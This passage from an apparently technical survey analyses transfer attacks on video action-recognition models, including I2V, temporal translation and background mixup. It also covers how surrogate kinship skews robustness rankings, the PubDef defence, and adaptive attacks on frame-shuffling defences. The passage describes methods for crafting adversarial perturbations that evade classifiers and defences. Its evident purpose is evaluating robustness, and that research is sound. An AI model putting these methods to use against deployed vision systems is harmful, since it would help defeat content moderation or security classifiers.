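| Architecture family, but not the exact backbone | +3.7 | +7.1 |

These effects are large, given average success rates of only 7% for AutoAttack and 20% for CW-EOT. No single correction for kinship will work for both attacks, because AutoAttack's success rate rises mostly when the victim shares the surrogate's backbone, while CW-EOT's rises more when it shares the surrogate's pretraining. Changing the attack could therefore change the ranking of the victims even if the surrogate stayed the same.

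A tester might try to avoid this problem by attacking each victim with whichever surrogate works best against it. Mamede and colleagues did so image by image, counting an attack as successful if a perturbation from any other detector worked. These attacks fooled the average detector on 96% of images, which leaves little room to rank the detectors. When they excluded surrogates that had the victim's backbone or its complete set of manipulated training images, the average fell to 64%. But they still allowed surrogates with the same pretraining, and for CW-EOT, shared pretraining mattered more than any other similarity between surrogate and victim.

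The experiment is limited as evidence about video because its models classify single images into two classes. Each of the 60 configurations was also trained only once, so the results don't show how much success rates would vary if the same detector were retrained. The effect of pretraining is still hard to dismiss. Fine-tuning on deepfakes evidently left much of the network's sensitivity from pretraining in place, and fine-tuning an ImageNet network on Kinetics may do the same.

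*Boosting Adversarial Transferability using Dynamic Cues* (Naseer, Mahmood and colleagues, 2023) compared three image surrogates for attacking video models. The surrogates had the same vision-transformer architecture but different pretraining. DeiT-B learned from ImageNet's labels, DINO from ImageNet images without labels, and CLIP from images paired with text. In the basic version of the test, the attacker lowers the cosine similarity between clean and attacked features, as in I2V, with a budget of 16/255. The table shows the accuracy of two video models on 1,500 Kinetics-400 videos under an attack that uses momentum and random resizing.

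| Surrogate | TimeSformer | ResNet3D |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 75.6% | 60.5% |
| DeiT-B | 57.8% | 30.5% |
| DINO | 51.8% | 27.6% |
| CLIP | 61.0% | 32.8% |

In this test, DINO was the strongest surrogate against both victims and CLIP was the weakest. TimeSformer extends a vision transformer to video and normally starts from one trained on ImageNet labels, so DeiT-B is its closest relative among the surrogates, but DINO was more effective against it. Changing the surrogate's pretraining shifted the results for both victims in the same direction by broadly similar amounts, so the differences seem to come more from the surrogate itself than from its similarity to the victim.

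TimeSformer lost 19 to 31% of its original accuracy, and the convolutional ResNet3D lost 46 to 54%. This is the reverse of what would be expected from shared architecture, since TimeSformer and all three surrogates are transformers. Either ResNet3D is so fragile that shared architecture hardly matters, or perturbations made with transformers happen to work well on convolutional networks. Testing a convolutional surrogate would help to decide, as would results on other datasets. On Something-Something v2, a collection of short clips of hand actions, the two victims lost similar shares of their accuracy (46% and 42% with DeiT-B).

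Pretraining the surrogate doesn't always help the attacker. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* found that in image classification, pretrained surrogates were worse for untargeted attacks but better for targeted ones, while in gender classification they were better for both. In some newer systems, how closely the surrogate is related to the target also matters. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026) found that attacks on a robot-control model worked best when built on its direct ancestor and hardly worked when built on an unrelated model.

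Pretraining on video alone is the least explored case. VideoMAE learns by filling in hidden parts of unlabelled videos, so it doesn't have to share weights or pretraining images with an ImageNet surrogate. Using attacks run directly on the victim model, Plinskiy and colleagues report average success rates of 69% against VideoMAE, 69% against UniFormerV2 and 72% against ActionCLIP, which builds on CLIP. If I2V rarely fooled VideoMAE but often fooled the other two, the reason would more likely be that VideoMAE is unrelated to the surrogate than that it is more robust.

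Plinskiy and colleagues conclude from their whole benchmark that how a model combines evidence over time matters more for robustness than generic pretraining does. But their models differ in design, size and training data all at once, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of either factor.

### One architecture, several starting points

A cleaner experiment would train one video architecture on Kinetics-400 from several starting points: random weights, ImageNet pretraining with labels, ImageNet pretraining without labels, CLIP, and video-only pretraining. The tester would keep the frames, resolution and fine-tuning the same, repeat each training run with several random seeds, and attack every resulting model using each of the pretrained image models.

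With two starting points, the effect of kinship is easy to calculate:

kinship effect = average success on related pairs − average success on unrelated pairs

In the invented example at the start, attack P fooled model A on 75% of its correctly classified videos using A's own image model and on 25% using B's. It fooled B on 70% using B's image model and on 30% using A's. The related pairs average 72.5% and the unrelated pairs 27.5%, so using a related surrogate adds 45 points. Each surrogate and each victim appears once in each average, so the difference doesn't depend on whether one surrogate is stronger overall or one victim is easier to fool overall.

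The models trained from random weights don't start from an image model, so they serve as a baseline. If ImageNet surrogates fool the ImageNet-initialised model more often than they fool the baseline, but CLIP surrogates don't, the likely cause is the ImageNet pretraining that the model shares with the ImageNet surrogates. If every surrogate fools it more often, ImageNet pretraining has probably made the model more fragile in general. A tester could check this with a white-box attack by comparing the smallest budget at which it succeeds on each model, since a large budget would hide the difference.

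Clean accuracy will be hard to equalise, since a model trained from random weights usually ends up less accurate. Training it for longer narrows the gap but means the models also differ in training length. The tester's best option is probably to report results both on the shared videos and on each model's own set, and to check whether the kinship effect appears in both.

A separate test should vary the length of fine-tuning. If a video model resembles the image model it started from because it inherited the weights, the resemblance should weaken as fine-tuning changes those weights. Longer fine-tuning should make less difference if the resemblance comes mainly from shared architecture.

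### Why kinship may be a real weakness

A security engineer could reasonably object to treating kinship between models as a nuisance to be removed. Many video models are built from a few popular public networks, and attackers can download the same networks. If an attack made with one of those networks succeeds against a video model built from it, the vulnerability is real. Mamede and colleagues likewise argue that public pretrained models belong in the threat model. On this view, averaging out the effect of kinship would make the models most exposed to such attacks look more robust than they are.

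The objection is right about deployment, and it changes what the tester should average over. The relevant figure is the success rate the victim can expect from the attackers it will actually face:

expected success rate = Σ (share of attackers using surrogate s) × (success rate with surrogate s)

If every attacker uses I2V with either SqueezeNet or ResNet-101, and a share q of them uses ResNet-101, the expected rate is 62.5 + 12.25q for SlowFast-101 and 55.5 + 31.75q for TPN-101. These rates are equal when q is about 0.36, so TPN-101 is safer if fewer than 36% of attackers use ResNet-101, and SlowFast-101 is safer if more do.

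Nobody knows q, and it would change over time. An attacker who reads Wei and colleagues' results will choose ResNet-101, and one who suspects that the victim started from a particular public model will choose that model. A ranking based on today's popular surrogates can therefore go out of date even if the victims don't change. It is also a poor guide to models that start from private weights, because a company could avoid some kinship that way without making its model any less fragile. When a deployed model has a public ancestor, it is worth reporting the success rates from that ancestor and from unrelated surrogates separately, because replacing the starting weights may lower the first without changing the second.

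## Does an image-based attack test what is particular to video?

An image model can't use movement or the order of frames, as a video model may, even if it shares weights or training data with its victim. I2V works on each frame separately, so shuffling the frames, running I2V and putting them back in order would produce the same attacked clip. I2V therefore can't target motion, but it may still mislead a model that relies on motion, because that model also takes the altered frames as input.

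### The comparison that I2V lost

Attacks computed on TPN-101 beat I2V on Kinetics-400. Wei and colleagues suggested that this might be because TPN-101 captures motion better than image models do, and Kinetics-400 contains more motion than UCF-101. Two other results make this explanation doubtful.

*Boosting the Transferability of Video Adversarial Examples via Temporal Translation*, by the same four researchers, concludes that TPN-101 is less sensitive to temporal patterns, because shifting its input in time hardly improved the attacks computed on it. The two claims are compatible only if TPN-101 responds to movement but not much to its exact timing.

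The other result comes from a later comparison on Kinetics-400 in *Global-Local Characteristic Excited Cross-Modal Attacks from Images to Videos* (Wang, Guo and Wang, 2023). The table shows average success rates against four victim models, all Non-local or SlowFast. "Fine-tuned" means that a further step strengthened the perturbation's effect on the surrogate's features.

| Attack | Surrogate | Success rate |
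|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | TPN-101 | 52.5% |
| MI-FGSM, fine-tuned | TPN-101 | 81.1% |
| TAP | TPN-101 | 67.8% |
| TAP, fine-tuned | TPN-101 | 82.6% |
| I2V | DenseNet-121 | 81.7% |

When the same researchers reran I2V with its original four image networks, it averaged 74% over these victims. Switching to a single different image network, DenseNet-121, thus closed nearly all of the gap, although it can't detect motion either. Fine-tuning also added 15 to 29 points to the attacks that used TPN-101. Any remaining advantage could come from similarity to the victims, since TPN-101 has a 3D ResNet backbone and was trained on Kinetics-400, like all four of them.

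### How much a single frame gives away

An attack that ignores motion can do well if the model it targets mostly ignores motion too. Hwang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Shuffling for Defending Deep Action Recognition Models against Adversarial Attacks*, took 1,900 Kinetics-400 clips that four video models all classified correctly and replaced every frame of each clip with copies of a single frame. The models still classified 62 to 69% of these motionless clips correctly. The share of clips that can be classified by appearance alone might be lower, because clips that all four models get right are probably easier than average, or higher, because a frozen clip is an unusual input.

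Recognizing the actions in UCF-101 also depends heavily on appearance. *Is Appearance Free Action Recognition Possible?* (2022) trained a ResNet-50 on single frames from the dataset. Of the dataset's five groups of actions, only "body motion" had five or more classes on which the network scored below 25%. *REPAIR* (2019) describes substantial portions of UCF-101 and Kinetics as solvable without temporal information. It adds that video models differ in how much they depend on static cues, with C2D depending on them much more than TSN or I3D.

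Something-Something v2, by contrast, deliberately includes classes such as "moving something from left to right" and "moving something from right to left" (*Quantifying and Learning Static vs. Dynamic Information in Deep Spatiotemporal Networks*, 2022). A single frame from the middle of the action could come from either class.

If a model can recognise a share s of its correctly classified clips from appearance alone, the success rate of an attack is

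success = s × (success on appearance clips) + (1 − s) × (success on motion clips)

Suppose an image-based attack fools a model on 90% of appearance clips and 20% of motion clips. It would succeed 69% of the time on a dataset where s, the share of appearance clips, is 0.7, and 34% of the time on one where s is 0.2. A tester who used only the first dataset would overestimate how well the attack works against models that need motion.

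The best available figures don't support this worry, though it is plausible. Naseer and colleagues ran their DINO attack on TimeSformer on three datasets besides Kinetics-400. They also measured how well DINO itself classified the videos when they froze its weights and trained only a small module to feed it information from the frames. These results, in the third column of the table, are a rough guide to how useful image features are for classifying the videos in each dataset.

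| Dataset | TimeSformer, no attack | Adapted DINO, no attack | TimeSformer under attack | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF-101 | 90.6% | 79.5% | 64.9% | 28% |
| Kinetics-400 | 75.6% | 57.4% | 51.8% | 31% |
| HMDB-51 | 59.1% | 45.1% | 23.1% | 61% |
| Something-Something v2 | 45.1% | 17.4% | 22.6% | 50% |

On Something-Something, adapted DINO reaches only 39% of TimeSformer's accuracy, compared with 76 to 88% on the other three datasets. The image-based attack still removes half of TimeSformer's accuracy there, more than on UCF-101 or Kinetics-400, even though DINO's low accuracy implies that the attack should be weakest on Something-Something.

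There are at least two possible reasons. A model has to locate the hand and the object in each frame before it can detect which way they move, so damaging their appearance also makes their motion harder to detect. Alternatively, TimeSformer may be less confident in its predictions on the harder datasets, so any disturbance would cause more errors. Testing it with random noise at the same budget would help separate these explanations. A high success rate on a motion dataset doesn't by itself show that the attack disturbed the model's use of motion.

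### Attacks that take time into account

Several researchers have tried to make transfer attacks use temporal information, but an experiment by Hwang and colleagues suggests that this may gain little, at least on Kinetics-400. With full access to the victim model and a perturbation budget of 4/255, they compared perturbations optimised jointly over all frames with perturbations computed separately for each frame. The joint attack reduced the four models' accuracies to 0.3 to 8.3%, and the frame-by-frame attack reduced them to 1.0 to 11.8%. Applying the same perturbation to every frame was clearly less effective, leaving accuracies of 8.3 to 27.5%. Varying the perturbation from frame to frame therefore evidently helps, but optimising the frames jointly adds little.

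**Temporal translation** requires a video model as surrogate. Its inventors first measured which frames mattered to each of six video models by blanking out one frame at a time. The resulting rankings had almost nothing in common between designs, with correlations of 0.06 to 0.13. A perturbation concentrated on the surrogate's favourite frames may thus miss the ones that matter to the victim. To avoid this, the attacker shifts the clip by up to seven frames in each direction, computes a gradient for each of the 15 versions, shifts the gradients back and averages them:

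g = Σᵢ wᵢ · shift₋ᵢ( ∇L(shiftᵢ(x), y) ), for i from −7 to 7

Smaller shifts get larger weights wᵢ. The average success rate was 61.6% on Kinetics-400 and 48.6% on UCF-101, at a budget of 16/255.

Averaging 15 gradients could help whatever the shifts were, as TA-Bench found for image attacks, but the kind of shift also matters. When the researchers moved frames to random positions instead of nearby ones, the ten-step version of the attack succeeded 23% of the time instead of 43%. But the method is meant to make a perturbation depend less on timing, so we can infer little from its success about how well the victim model uses motion.

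**The global and local attack** of Wang, Guo and Wang needs only image models. Its global part extends I2V by blending randomly chosen pairs of frames and pushing the features of each attacked blend away from those of the clean blend. Its local part also makes the features of neighbouring attacked frames less alike. An image model processes one frame at a time, but the attacker can measure this similarity by comparing the model's outputs for two frames. With four image networks, the full attack succeeded 82.3% of the time on Kinetics-400, compared with 78.8% for the researchers' rerun of I2V. On UCF-101 the figures were 72.6% and 68.2%.

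Only the local part depends on the order of the frames, and it contributed little on Kinetics-400. Adding it to I2V changed the success rate by −0.6 to +2.4 points, depending on the image network, while the global part added 1.5 to 9.6 points. The largest local gain, with VGG-16 as the surrogate, appeared at only one setting of the local part's weight. I2V alone succeeded 56.4% of the time and the version with the local part 58.8%, but the rate was 56.3% when the weight was ten times larger or smaller. On UCF-101 the local part helped more, by up to 6.1 points, although one would expect the reverse if Kinetics-400 contains more motion.

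The attack in **Breaking Temporal Consistency** (Kim, Son and colleagues, 2023) also needs only an image model, and it uses still images from ImageNet instead of videos. It computes a universal perturbation, 32 frames of changes that the attacker can add to any clip. As in I2V, the method looks for changes that move each image's features away from their clean values. It also requires that neighbouring perturbation frames produce dissimilar features when added to the same image. When the attacker adds the perturbation to a video, the image model's features jump from frame to frame even if the scene hardly moves.

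Using ResNet-101, this attack succeeded 79.3% of the time on Kinetics-400 and 52.0% on UCF-101, compared with 65.9% and 30.5% for a universal version of I2V. Some of the improvement came from random noise that Kim and colleagues added during optimisation. But when they kept total computation the same, using part of it to make neighbouring frames dissimilar worked much better than using all of it for more noise.

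This is better evidence that time matters than the other image-only attack provides. But a perturbation computed before the attacker has seen the clip can't target the movement in it. It adds its own flicker instead, and repeating two perturbation frames worked about as well as using 32. The attack therefore tests whether a video model tolerates flicker, which no test on single images could reveal, but not whether the model follows an action reliably.

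Naseer and colleagues trained a module called temporal prompts for DINO and other image transformers. It turns each frame into one extra input token, so the frozen image model receives a single full frame plus a short summary of all the others. The attacker doesn't need a ready-made video model but does need labelled videos, which in the main tests came from the victim model's own training set. The DINO attack lowered TimeSformer's accuracy on Kinetics-400 to 35.8% with the module, compared with 51.8% without it.

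If the module helps because it captures motion, it should help most on Something-Something. But it removed 68% of the accuracy that the plain DINO attack had left on HMDB-51, and about 30% on each of Something-Something, UCF-101 and Kinetics-400. The module also lets the attack increase the loss for the correct action label, whereas the plain attack only pushes features away from their clean values. Training the same module on shuffled videos would show how much of the gain comes from labels alone.

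**Background mixup**, the most recent of these attacks, requires the most extra components. Li, Ni and Pang (2025), in *Temporal Consistency Constrained Transferable Adversarial Attacks with Background Mixup for Action Recognition*, use a video surrogate and one background for each action. A segmentation model first removes the people and relevant objects from the backgrounds. A second network, trained by reinforcement learning, then picks a background and blends it into the clip at 20% strength. Finally, ten gradient steps alter the clip to push the surrogate's prediction towards the action that normally goes with that background, while keeping the gradients of neighbouring frames similar.

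The attack's success rate averaged 75.7% on Kinetics-400 and 69.3% on UCF-101, compared with 62.8% and 52.5% for temporal translation in the same tests. Part of the network's reward depends on how other target models respond to the blended clip, so this is not a pure transfer attack. Without that reward, success rates on UCF-101 were 4 to 13 points lower.

Li, Ni and Pang's results also make it hard to say what a temporal term does. Removing the requirement that neighbouring gradients be similar lowered the success rate by 8 to 12 points on UCF-101, yet Kim and colleagues raised success by making the features of neighbouring frames less alike. These results don't strictly contradict each other, since one concerns gradients and the other features. But if encouraging either consistency or inconsistency can raise success, a higher success rate doesn't identify a particular weakness in how the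 victim handles time. The blending module, which exploits the link between actions and their usual scenery, was also more effective on its own than the gradient module against five of the six victims.

| Attack | Surrogate | What else the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| I2V | image model | nothing |
| Temporal translation | video model | the clip's label |
| Global and local attack | image model | nothing |
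| Breaking temporal consistency | image model | still images |
| Temporal prompts | image model with a trained module | labelled videos |
| Background mixup | video model | labelled videos, a segmentation model, other models' scores |

### When the victim reads different frames

A perturbation that depends on timing is easy to disrupt. Hwang and colleagues attacked their four models with full access to them, then shuffled the frames of each attacked clip, leaving each frame's perturbation in place. Before shuffling, no model classified more than 8.3% of the clips correctly. Afterwards, three of the four classified more than half correctly, and I3D and SlowFast did nearly as well as on shuffled clips that had not been attacked. Hwang and colleagues propose shuffling as a defence, and Plinskiy and colleagues include temporal defences in their benchmark.

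I2V perturbations should survive shuffling better, since each one depends only on its own frame. It also shouldn't matter much if the victim skips some frames, as long as the attacker has perturbed every frame. But researchers usually perturb only the clip they feed to the victim. For example, an attacker might perturb every other frame of a 64-frame stretch in a 300-frame video. If the victim then samples 32 frames evenly from the whole video, about seven will fall within that stretch, and only three or four of those will be perturbed. So an attack that succeeds on the prepared clip could fail completely on the full video.

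Where the clip starts also matters. Temporal translation averages over shifts to allow for small changes in the starting point. Kim and colleagues tested their perturbation at shifts of one to eight frames and found that its success stayed steady. They also repeated the 32-frame perturbation to cover the 64-frame clips their Kinetics models use, so their Kinetics results already include a mismatch in length.

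Software that changes a video's frame rate sometimes blends neighbouring frames, which should weaken attacks whose perturbations differ between those frames. If two perturbations each change a pixel value by +ε or −ε with unrelated signs, they cancel half the time when averaged, and the average size of the change falls to ε/2. Averaging leaves identical perturbations unchanged. An attack that perturbs each frame in the same way could therefore be weaker than one that varies its perturbations on a prepared clip, but stronger on a converted file.

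An untargeted attack can fool a video model on every clip and still fail when the model averages its scores over clips. Suppose the victim model averages over ten clips. On each attacked clip, it gives 30% to the correct label and 60% to a wrong one, but the wrong label is different each time. The correct label then averages 30%, and each of the ten wrong labels averages little more than 6%. The attack success rate is 100% by clip but 0% by video. Real attacks are unlikely to spread their errors so evenly, but nothing in I2V pushes the clips toward the same wrong label.

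### Separating appearance from motion

Before any attack, a tester can shuffle the frames of each clip to find out which clips the victim model recognises from appearance. Clips that the model still classifies correctly in several random orders form the appearance group, and clips that it classifies correctly only in the original order form the motion group. The tester then attacks the clips in both groups with their frames in the original order.

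A lower success rate on the motion group would suggest that I2V misses something. But the groups may also differ in how sure the victim is of its answers, so the test needs a second attack, computed on a video surrogate, for comparison. Suppose the results are as follows:

| Group | I2V | Attack from a video surrogate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 80% | 82% | 2 points |
| Motion | 45% | 70% | 25 points |

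I2V's shortfall is 23 points larger on the motion group. If motion clips were simply harder or easier to attack, the difference should appear in both attacks. A video surrogate may also be more closely related to the victim, so the tester should repeat the second attack with a copy of the surrogate trained on shuffled clips. The copy would have the same architecture and training videos but could not have learned the order of events. If attacks from the copy worked as well on the motion group as those from the original, knowledge of order would not explain I2V's shortfall.

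Shuffling a clip's frames after computing the perturbation, as Hwang and colleagues did, tests whether the perturbation depends on its position. To test whether an attack works better when the victim model has no motion to use, the tester has to shuffle the frames first and then compute a new perturbation for the shuffled clip. The two procedures give the same result for I2V but not for temporal translation.

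Shuffling frames is an imperfect way to remove motion. Hwang and colleagues trained a network on artificial clips in which only the direction of movement revealed the class. After complete shuffling, the network was still right 28.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing, perhaps because some runs of frames stayed in order. Repeating one frame removes all motion, so it is a useful second check.

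The wrong labels also help show whether an error involves motion or appearance. If the model labels an attacked clip of something moving left to right as "right to left", it still recognizes the kind of action but gets the direction wrong. If it chooses an action with a different kind of object, the error probably began with appearance.

Some suitable collections already exist. *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations* (2019) uses Mimetics, in which a mime artist performs Kinetics actions without the usual objects or scenery. *Disentangling Static and Dynamic Information for Reducing Static Bias in Action Recognition* (2025) picks out 13 UCF-101 classes that people find hard to recognise without seeing several frames, and 13 that they recognise easily even when the frames are out of order.

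If each group has n clips, success rates are near 50%, and the results are not negatively correlated, the standard error of the difference between the two shortfalls is at most about 1/√n. Thirteen UCF-101 classes have roughly 490 test clips in total, so the limit is about 4.5 percentage points. Tests of I2V usually use one clip per class, which would leave 13 clips in each group and raise the limit to 28 points.

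## Does surviving an image-transfer attack show that a video model is robust?

A video model that keeps most of its accuracy under I2V may be robust, or I2V may have missed its weaknesses. The score alone doesn't show which is true, because accuracy under any one attack is only an upper limit on robust accuracy.

### Why an attack gives only an upper limit

Let x be a test clip, y its correct label and S(x) the set of clips within the perturbation budget of x. Let r(x) be 1 if the model labels every clip in S(x) as y, and 0 otherwise. The clip counts towards the model's true robust accuracy, R, only if r(x) = 1.

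An attack picks a single clip from that set. Write a(x) = 1 if the model labels that clip correctly and a(x) = 0 if it doesn't. A model that is right about every clip in the set is also right about this one, so r(x) can't exceed a(x). Averaging over all test clips gives

R ≤ accuracy under the attack

This holds however weak the attack is. Even an attack that returns the clean clip unchanged gives a valid limit, which is the clean accuracy.

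A tester with k attacks can count a clip as robust only if the model survives all of them:

R ≤ average of min( a₁(x), …, aₖ(x) ) ≤ lowest accuracy under any single attack

Suppose a model labels 80 of 100 clips correctly, and 40 of those stay correct under attack P and 50 under attack Q. The lower score means that R is at most 40%. If only 25 clips survive both attacks, R is at most 25%. The tester needs the result for each clip to find this lower limit, because with the two published scores alone, the number of clips that survive both could be anything from 10 to 40.

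A low score is therefore more informative than a high one. If I2V fools a model on most clips, the model is not robust at that budget, whatever later tests find. After a high score, R could still be anywhere between zero and that score.

### When the surrogate is at fault

The I2V experiments show how loose a limit can be. The six models had labelled all the clean clips correctly, so their average robust accuracy can be at most 100% minus an attack's average success rate. On UCF-101, with ResNet-101 as the surrogate, dispersion reduction's 20% success rate gives a limit of 80%, while I2V's 62% gives a limit of 38%. A tester who had only dispersion reduction would have thought the same models far more robust. Changing the surrogate can have a similar effect, as it did for TPN-101.

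A tester who has the video model's weights can check whether clips survived because of the surrogate by running a white-box attack on them. If the white-box attack succeeds on nearly all of them, adversarial perturbations existed and the image model failed to find them. A tester without the weights can use a query attack instead, though its failures are harder to interpret.

### A classifier that resists transfer and little else

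Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) show in *PUBDEF* how large the gap can be for image classifiers. They trained a model specifically to resist attacks computed on public models, then tested it with 264 transfer attacks, one for each combination of 24 public models and 11 attack methods. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, where the adversarially trained model is the best one with the same architecture on the RobustBench leaderboard.

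| Model | No attack | Strongest of 264 transfer attacks | Square Attack, 100 queries | Square Attack, 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 96.3% | 0.0% | 36.6% | 0.2% |
| Adversarially trained | 85.3% | 68.8% | 77.9% | 67.3% |
| PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% | 55.2% | 8.8% |

A white-box attack reduced PubDef's accuracy to 0%. PubDef was 20 points more accurate than the adversarially trained model under transfer attacks, but 58 points less accurate under a 1,000-query attack. The order also reversed on ImageNet, where PubDef led by 63.0% to 36.2% under transfer attacks but trailed by 32.3% to 57.6% under 1,000 queries. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, PubDef's accuracy was 50.8% under transfer attacks but only 0.3% under 1,000 queries, slightly lower than that of a model with no defence.

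The training procedure explains this pattern. Sitawarin and colleagues sort public models into four groups by how their developers trained them: normally, to resist small changes to every pixel, to resist changes with a small total size, or to resist corruptions such as noise and blur. For CIFAR-10 they take one surrogate from each group, run the basic iterative attack on it in advance, and save four attacked versions of every training image. The new model then learns from clean images and from these saved ones:

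minimise L(f(x), y) + Σᵢ πᵢ L(f(xᵢ), y)

where xᵢ is the image attacked using surrogate i and πᵢ is the weight given to that attack. In practice, picking one attack at random for each training step worked about as well as anything more elaborate.

Ordinary adversarial training recomputes the perturbations against the model's current weights, so it can find new weaknesses as the model changes. PubDef generates its perturbations from surrogate models, so they don't depend on the weights of the model being trained. That model learns to withstand these perturbations, but nothing in its training removes weaknesses that can be found only with its own gradients.

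### Seen and unseen surrogates

PubDef generalises well to transfer attacks it was not trained on. Its accuracy was 90.3% under the strongest of its four training attacks, and 88.6% when the test included the other 260. On ImageNet, the drop was larger, from 70.6% to 63.0%.

Sitawarin and colleagues suspect that the 264 attacks resemble each other more than researchers had expected. For any one image, the attacks produce only 264 points in S(x), so their perturbations span at most 264 of the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image. On three images examined in detail, about 15 directions accounted for 90% of the variation among perturbations from each of the two groups of adversarially trained surrogates. PubDef may need to protect only a few small regions of S(x), whereas a defence against white-box attacks has to protect all of it.

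A long list of transfer attacks can thus be weaker evidence than its length suggests, and gaps in the list matter. When the researchers trained PubDef without one of the four groups, accuracy fell as follows:

| Group left out of training | Accuracy under the strongest transfer attack |
|---|---|
| None | 88.6% |
| Normal training | 83.4% |
| Small change per pixel | 80.6% |
| Small total change | 60.1% |
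| Corruptions | 56.9% |

In each case, the strongest attack came from the group left out. A tester whose surrogates also lacked that group would have missed that attack and reported a much higher score. I2V's four surrogates are all ordinary ImageNet classifiers, so they cover only one of these groups.

Even the 88.6% may be too high. It is the accuracy under the single attack that works best over the whole test set, but the assumed attacker may submit more than one input. If he could try a different attack on each image that survived, the relevant figure would be the share of images the model gets right under every attack, which can't be higher than 88.6% and is probably lower.

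### The case for measuring transfer anyway

Sitawarin and colleagues know that PubDef fails against white-box and query attacks. They argue that white-box tests give the attacker powers that few real attackers have, and that defending against those powers reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs too much. Models trained against white-box attacks were 11 to 18 points less accurate on ordinary inputs than the best undefended models, while PubDef was at most five points less accurate.

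A company can keep its model's weights secret, return only labels, limit queries and watch for suspicious sequences of them. None of these measures stops someone from downloading a public model, running a published attack on it and submitting the result. Such an attack needs few resources and little skill. Sitawarin and colleagues therefore propose a threat model in which the attacker has all the public models trained for the same task and may submit one or more perturbed inputs, but can't train a new model or run a query attack. They consider this realistic for tasks like authentication and malware detection, where a single failed attempt may expose the attacker.

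To cover query attacks, PubDef can be combined with an existing defence that adds random noise to each input. With the larger of two noise levels, PubDef still classified 79.8% of test images correctly after 1,000 Square Attack queries, about the same as the adversarially trained model with the same noise (78.9%). But the noise lowered PubDef's clean accuracy from 96.1% to 88.9%, which removes much of its advantage. An attacker who knew about the noise could repeat each query and average the scores to reduce its effect, so 79.8% is only an upper limit on PubDef's accuracy under attack.

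The argument justifies measuring resistance to public-model transfer as a property in its own right, but it depends on the company's other defences holding. Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge that leaked weights would defeat PubDef, and that a well-funded attacker could train a private surrogate. The transfer score does not show how far accuracy would then fall, and here it would fall to zero.

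### What carries over to video

In PubDef's threat model, the surrogates solve the same task as the victim. An ImageNet classifier doesn't solve the same task as a Kinetics model, and public Kinetics models are easy to find: Hwang and colleagues downloaded theirs from MMAction2, an open-source library. An attacker who can download an image model can usually download one of these as well. Since adding attacks can only lower the per-clip minimum,

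R ≤ accuracy under all public-model attacks ≤ accuracy under image-model attacks only

The image-only test therefore gives a looser limit than the test Sitawarin and colleagues used. It leaves out tools that their attacker would have.

If the victim's labels are private, as they may be for a company that sorts videos into its own moderation categories, there may be no public model for the same task. Public action classifiers, like image models, are trained for a different one. I2V suits this attacker well because it doesn't need a label. Restricting the attacker to image models is no longer arbitrary in this case, though a public video model might still be a better surrogate.

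Nothing in PubDef is specific to images, so a developer could build a video version by running I2V on a few image models in advance and training the video model on the resulting videos. If transfer attacks on video resemble each other as they do on images, the model would also resist I2V attacks from image models not used in training. But attacks that use queries or gradients might fool it as easily as before. A high score under I2V is therefore weaker evidence of robustness if the developer trained the model to resist that attack.

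PubDef shows that a model can survive transfer attacks without being robust, but it doesn't show that every model that survives them is fragile. The adversarially trained model in the table also survived most of the transfer attacks, and it resisted query attacks too. A useful experiment would take several video models that score similarly under I2V, some trained on I2V perturbations and some adversarially trained, and attack them all with unseen image surrogates, then with video surrogates, queries and gradients.

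### Which claim the score supports

Suppose a video model correctly labels 60% of 400 Kinetics clips under an I2V attack that has a perturbation limit of 16/255 and uses whichever of four image networks works best. The score directly supports the claim that, on those clips and at that limit, the model is right 60% of the time against an attacker who runs I2V on one of those networks, perturbs the frames the model reads, and submits one clip per video without first seeing any of the model's outputs.

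Ordinary statistics are enough to extend the claim to other Kinetics clips. To extend it to other image models, the tester needs evidence that the four networks represent them, such as a similar score on held-out surrogates. To extend it to attackers who have video models, query access or the weights, the tester needs to run those attacks, and PubDef shows that the results can be completely different.

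### Attacks that know about the defence

Many video defences leave the model alone and alter the input, for instance by shuffling frames or removing suspected perturbations. If D is such a defence, the defended model computes f(D(x)). A non-adaptive attacker computes his perturbation on f and ignores D. An adaptive attacker takes D into account. When D is random, a common way to do this is expectation over transformation (EOT), which draws the defence's random choices k times and follows the average gradient:

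g = (1/k) Σᵢ ∇L( f(Dᵢ(x′)), y )

An adaptive attacker can always use the non-adaptive perturbation, so a good adaptive attack should never leave the defended model with higher accuracy than the non-adaptive attack does.

The tests of temporal shuffling by Hwang and colleagues fail this check. Their defence replaces short runs of frames with nearby runs, does this ten times and combines the predictions. These are the accuracies of the defended models on 1,900 clips that the undefended models all classified correctly:

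| Model | No attack | Non-adaptive attack (I-FGSM) | Adaptive attack (EOT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 97.7% | 94.1% | 97.6% |
| SlowFast | 95.9% | 89.1% | 94.8% |
| ir-CSN | 88.1% | 70.3% | 74.3% |
| X3D | 90.8% | 37.6% | 52.2% |

Hwang and colleagues conclude that the defence works even against EOT, probably because there are too many frame orders for the attack to cover. But EOT was weaker than the simple attack on all four models, with and without the defence, so its scores add nothing to the limits the simple attack had already set.

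The number of possible frame orders may also be less of an obstacle to an attacker than it seems. With the settings chosen for I3D, the algorithm can produce about 420,000 arrangements of a 32-frame clip, but in each arrangement, every run of four frames comes from at most three frames away. An attacker could look for a perturbation that survives small shifts in time, as temporal translation does.

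A simpler option is to put the same perturbation on every frame, so that shuffling can't move it out of place. Hwang and colleagues tried such perturbations on undefended models, but not in their comparison of defences. *FeatureFool* (2025), an attack that makes no queries, also spreads one pattern over all the frames. More than 60 of its 100 adversarial videos still worked after temporal shuffling or after Defense Patterns, a defence that adds a learned overlay to the video, while two other attacks succeeded only about 40% of the time. Plinskiy and colleagues found that when I-FGSM had twice the original budget, average accuracy was 5.3% with shuffling and 5.2% with no defence.

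### Purification and compression

A purifier tries to remove the perturbation before the input reaches the classifier. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, do this for images by adding a little noise and then reconstructing a clean image with a diffusion model, a kind of image generator. They also worked out how to compute gradients through the whole reconstruction so they could test the purifier with strong adaptive attacks.

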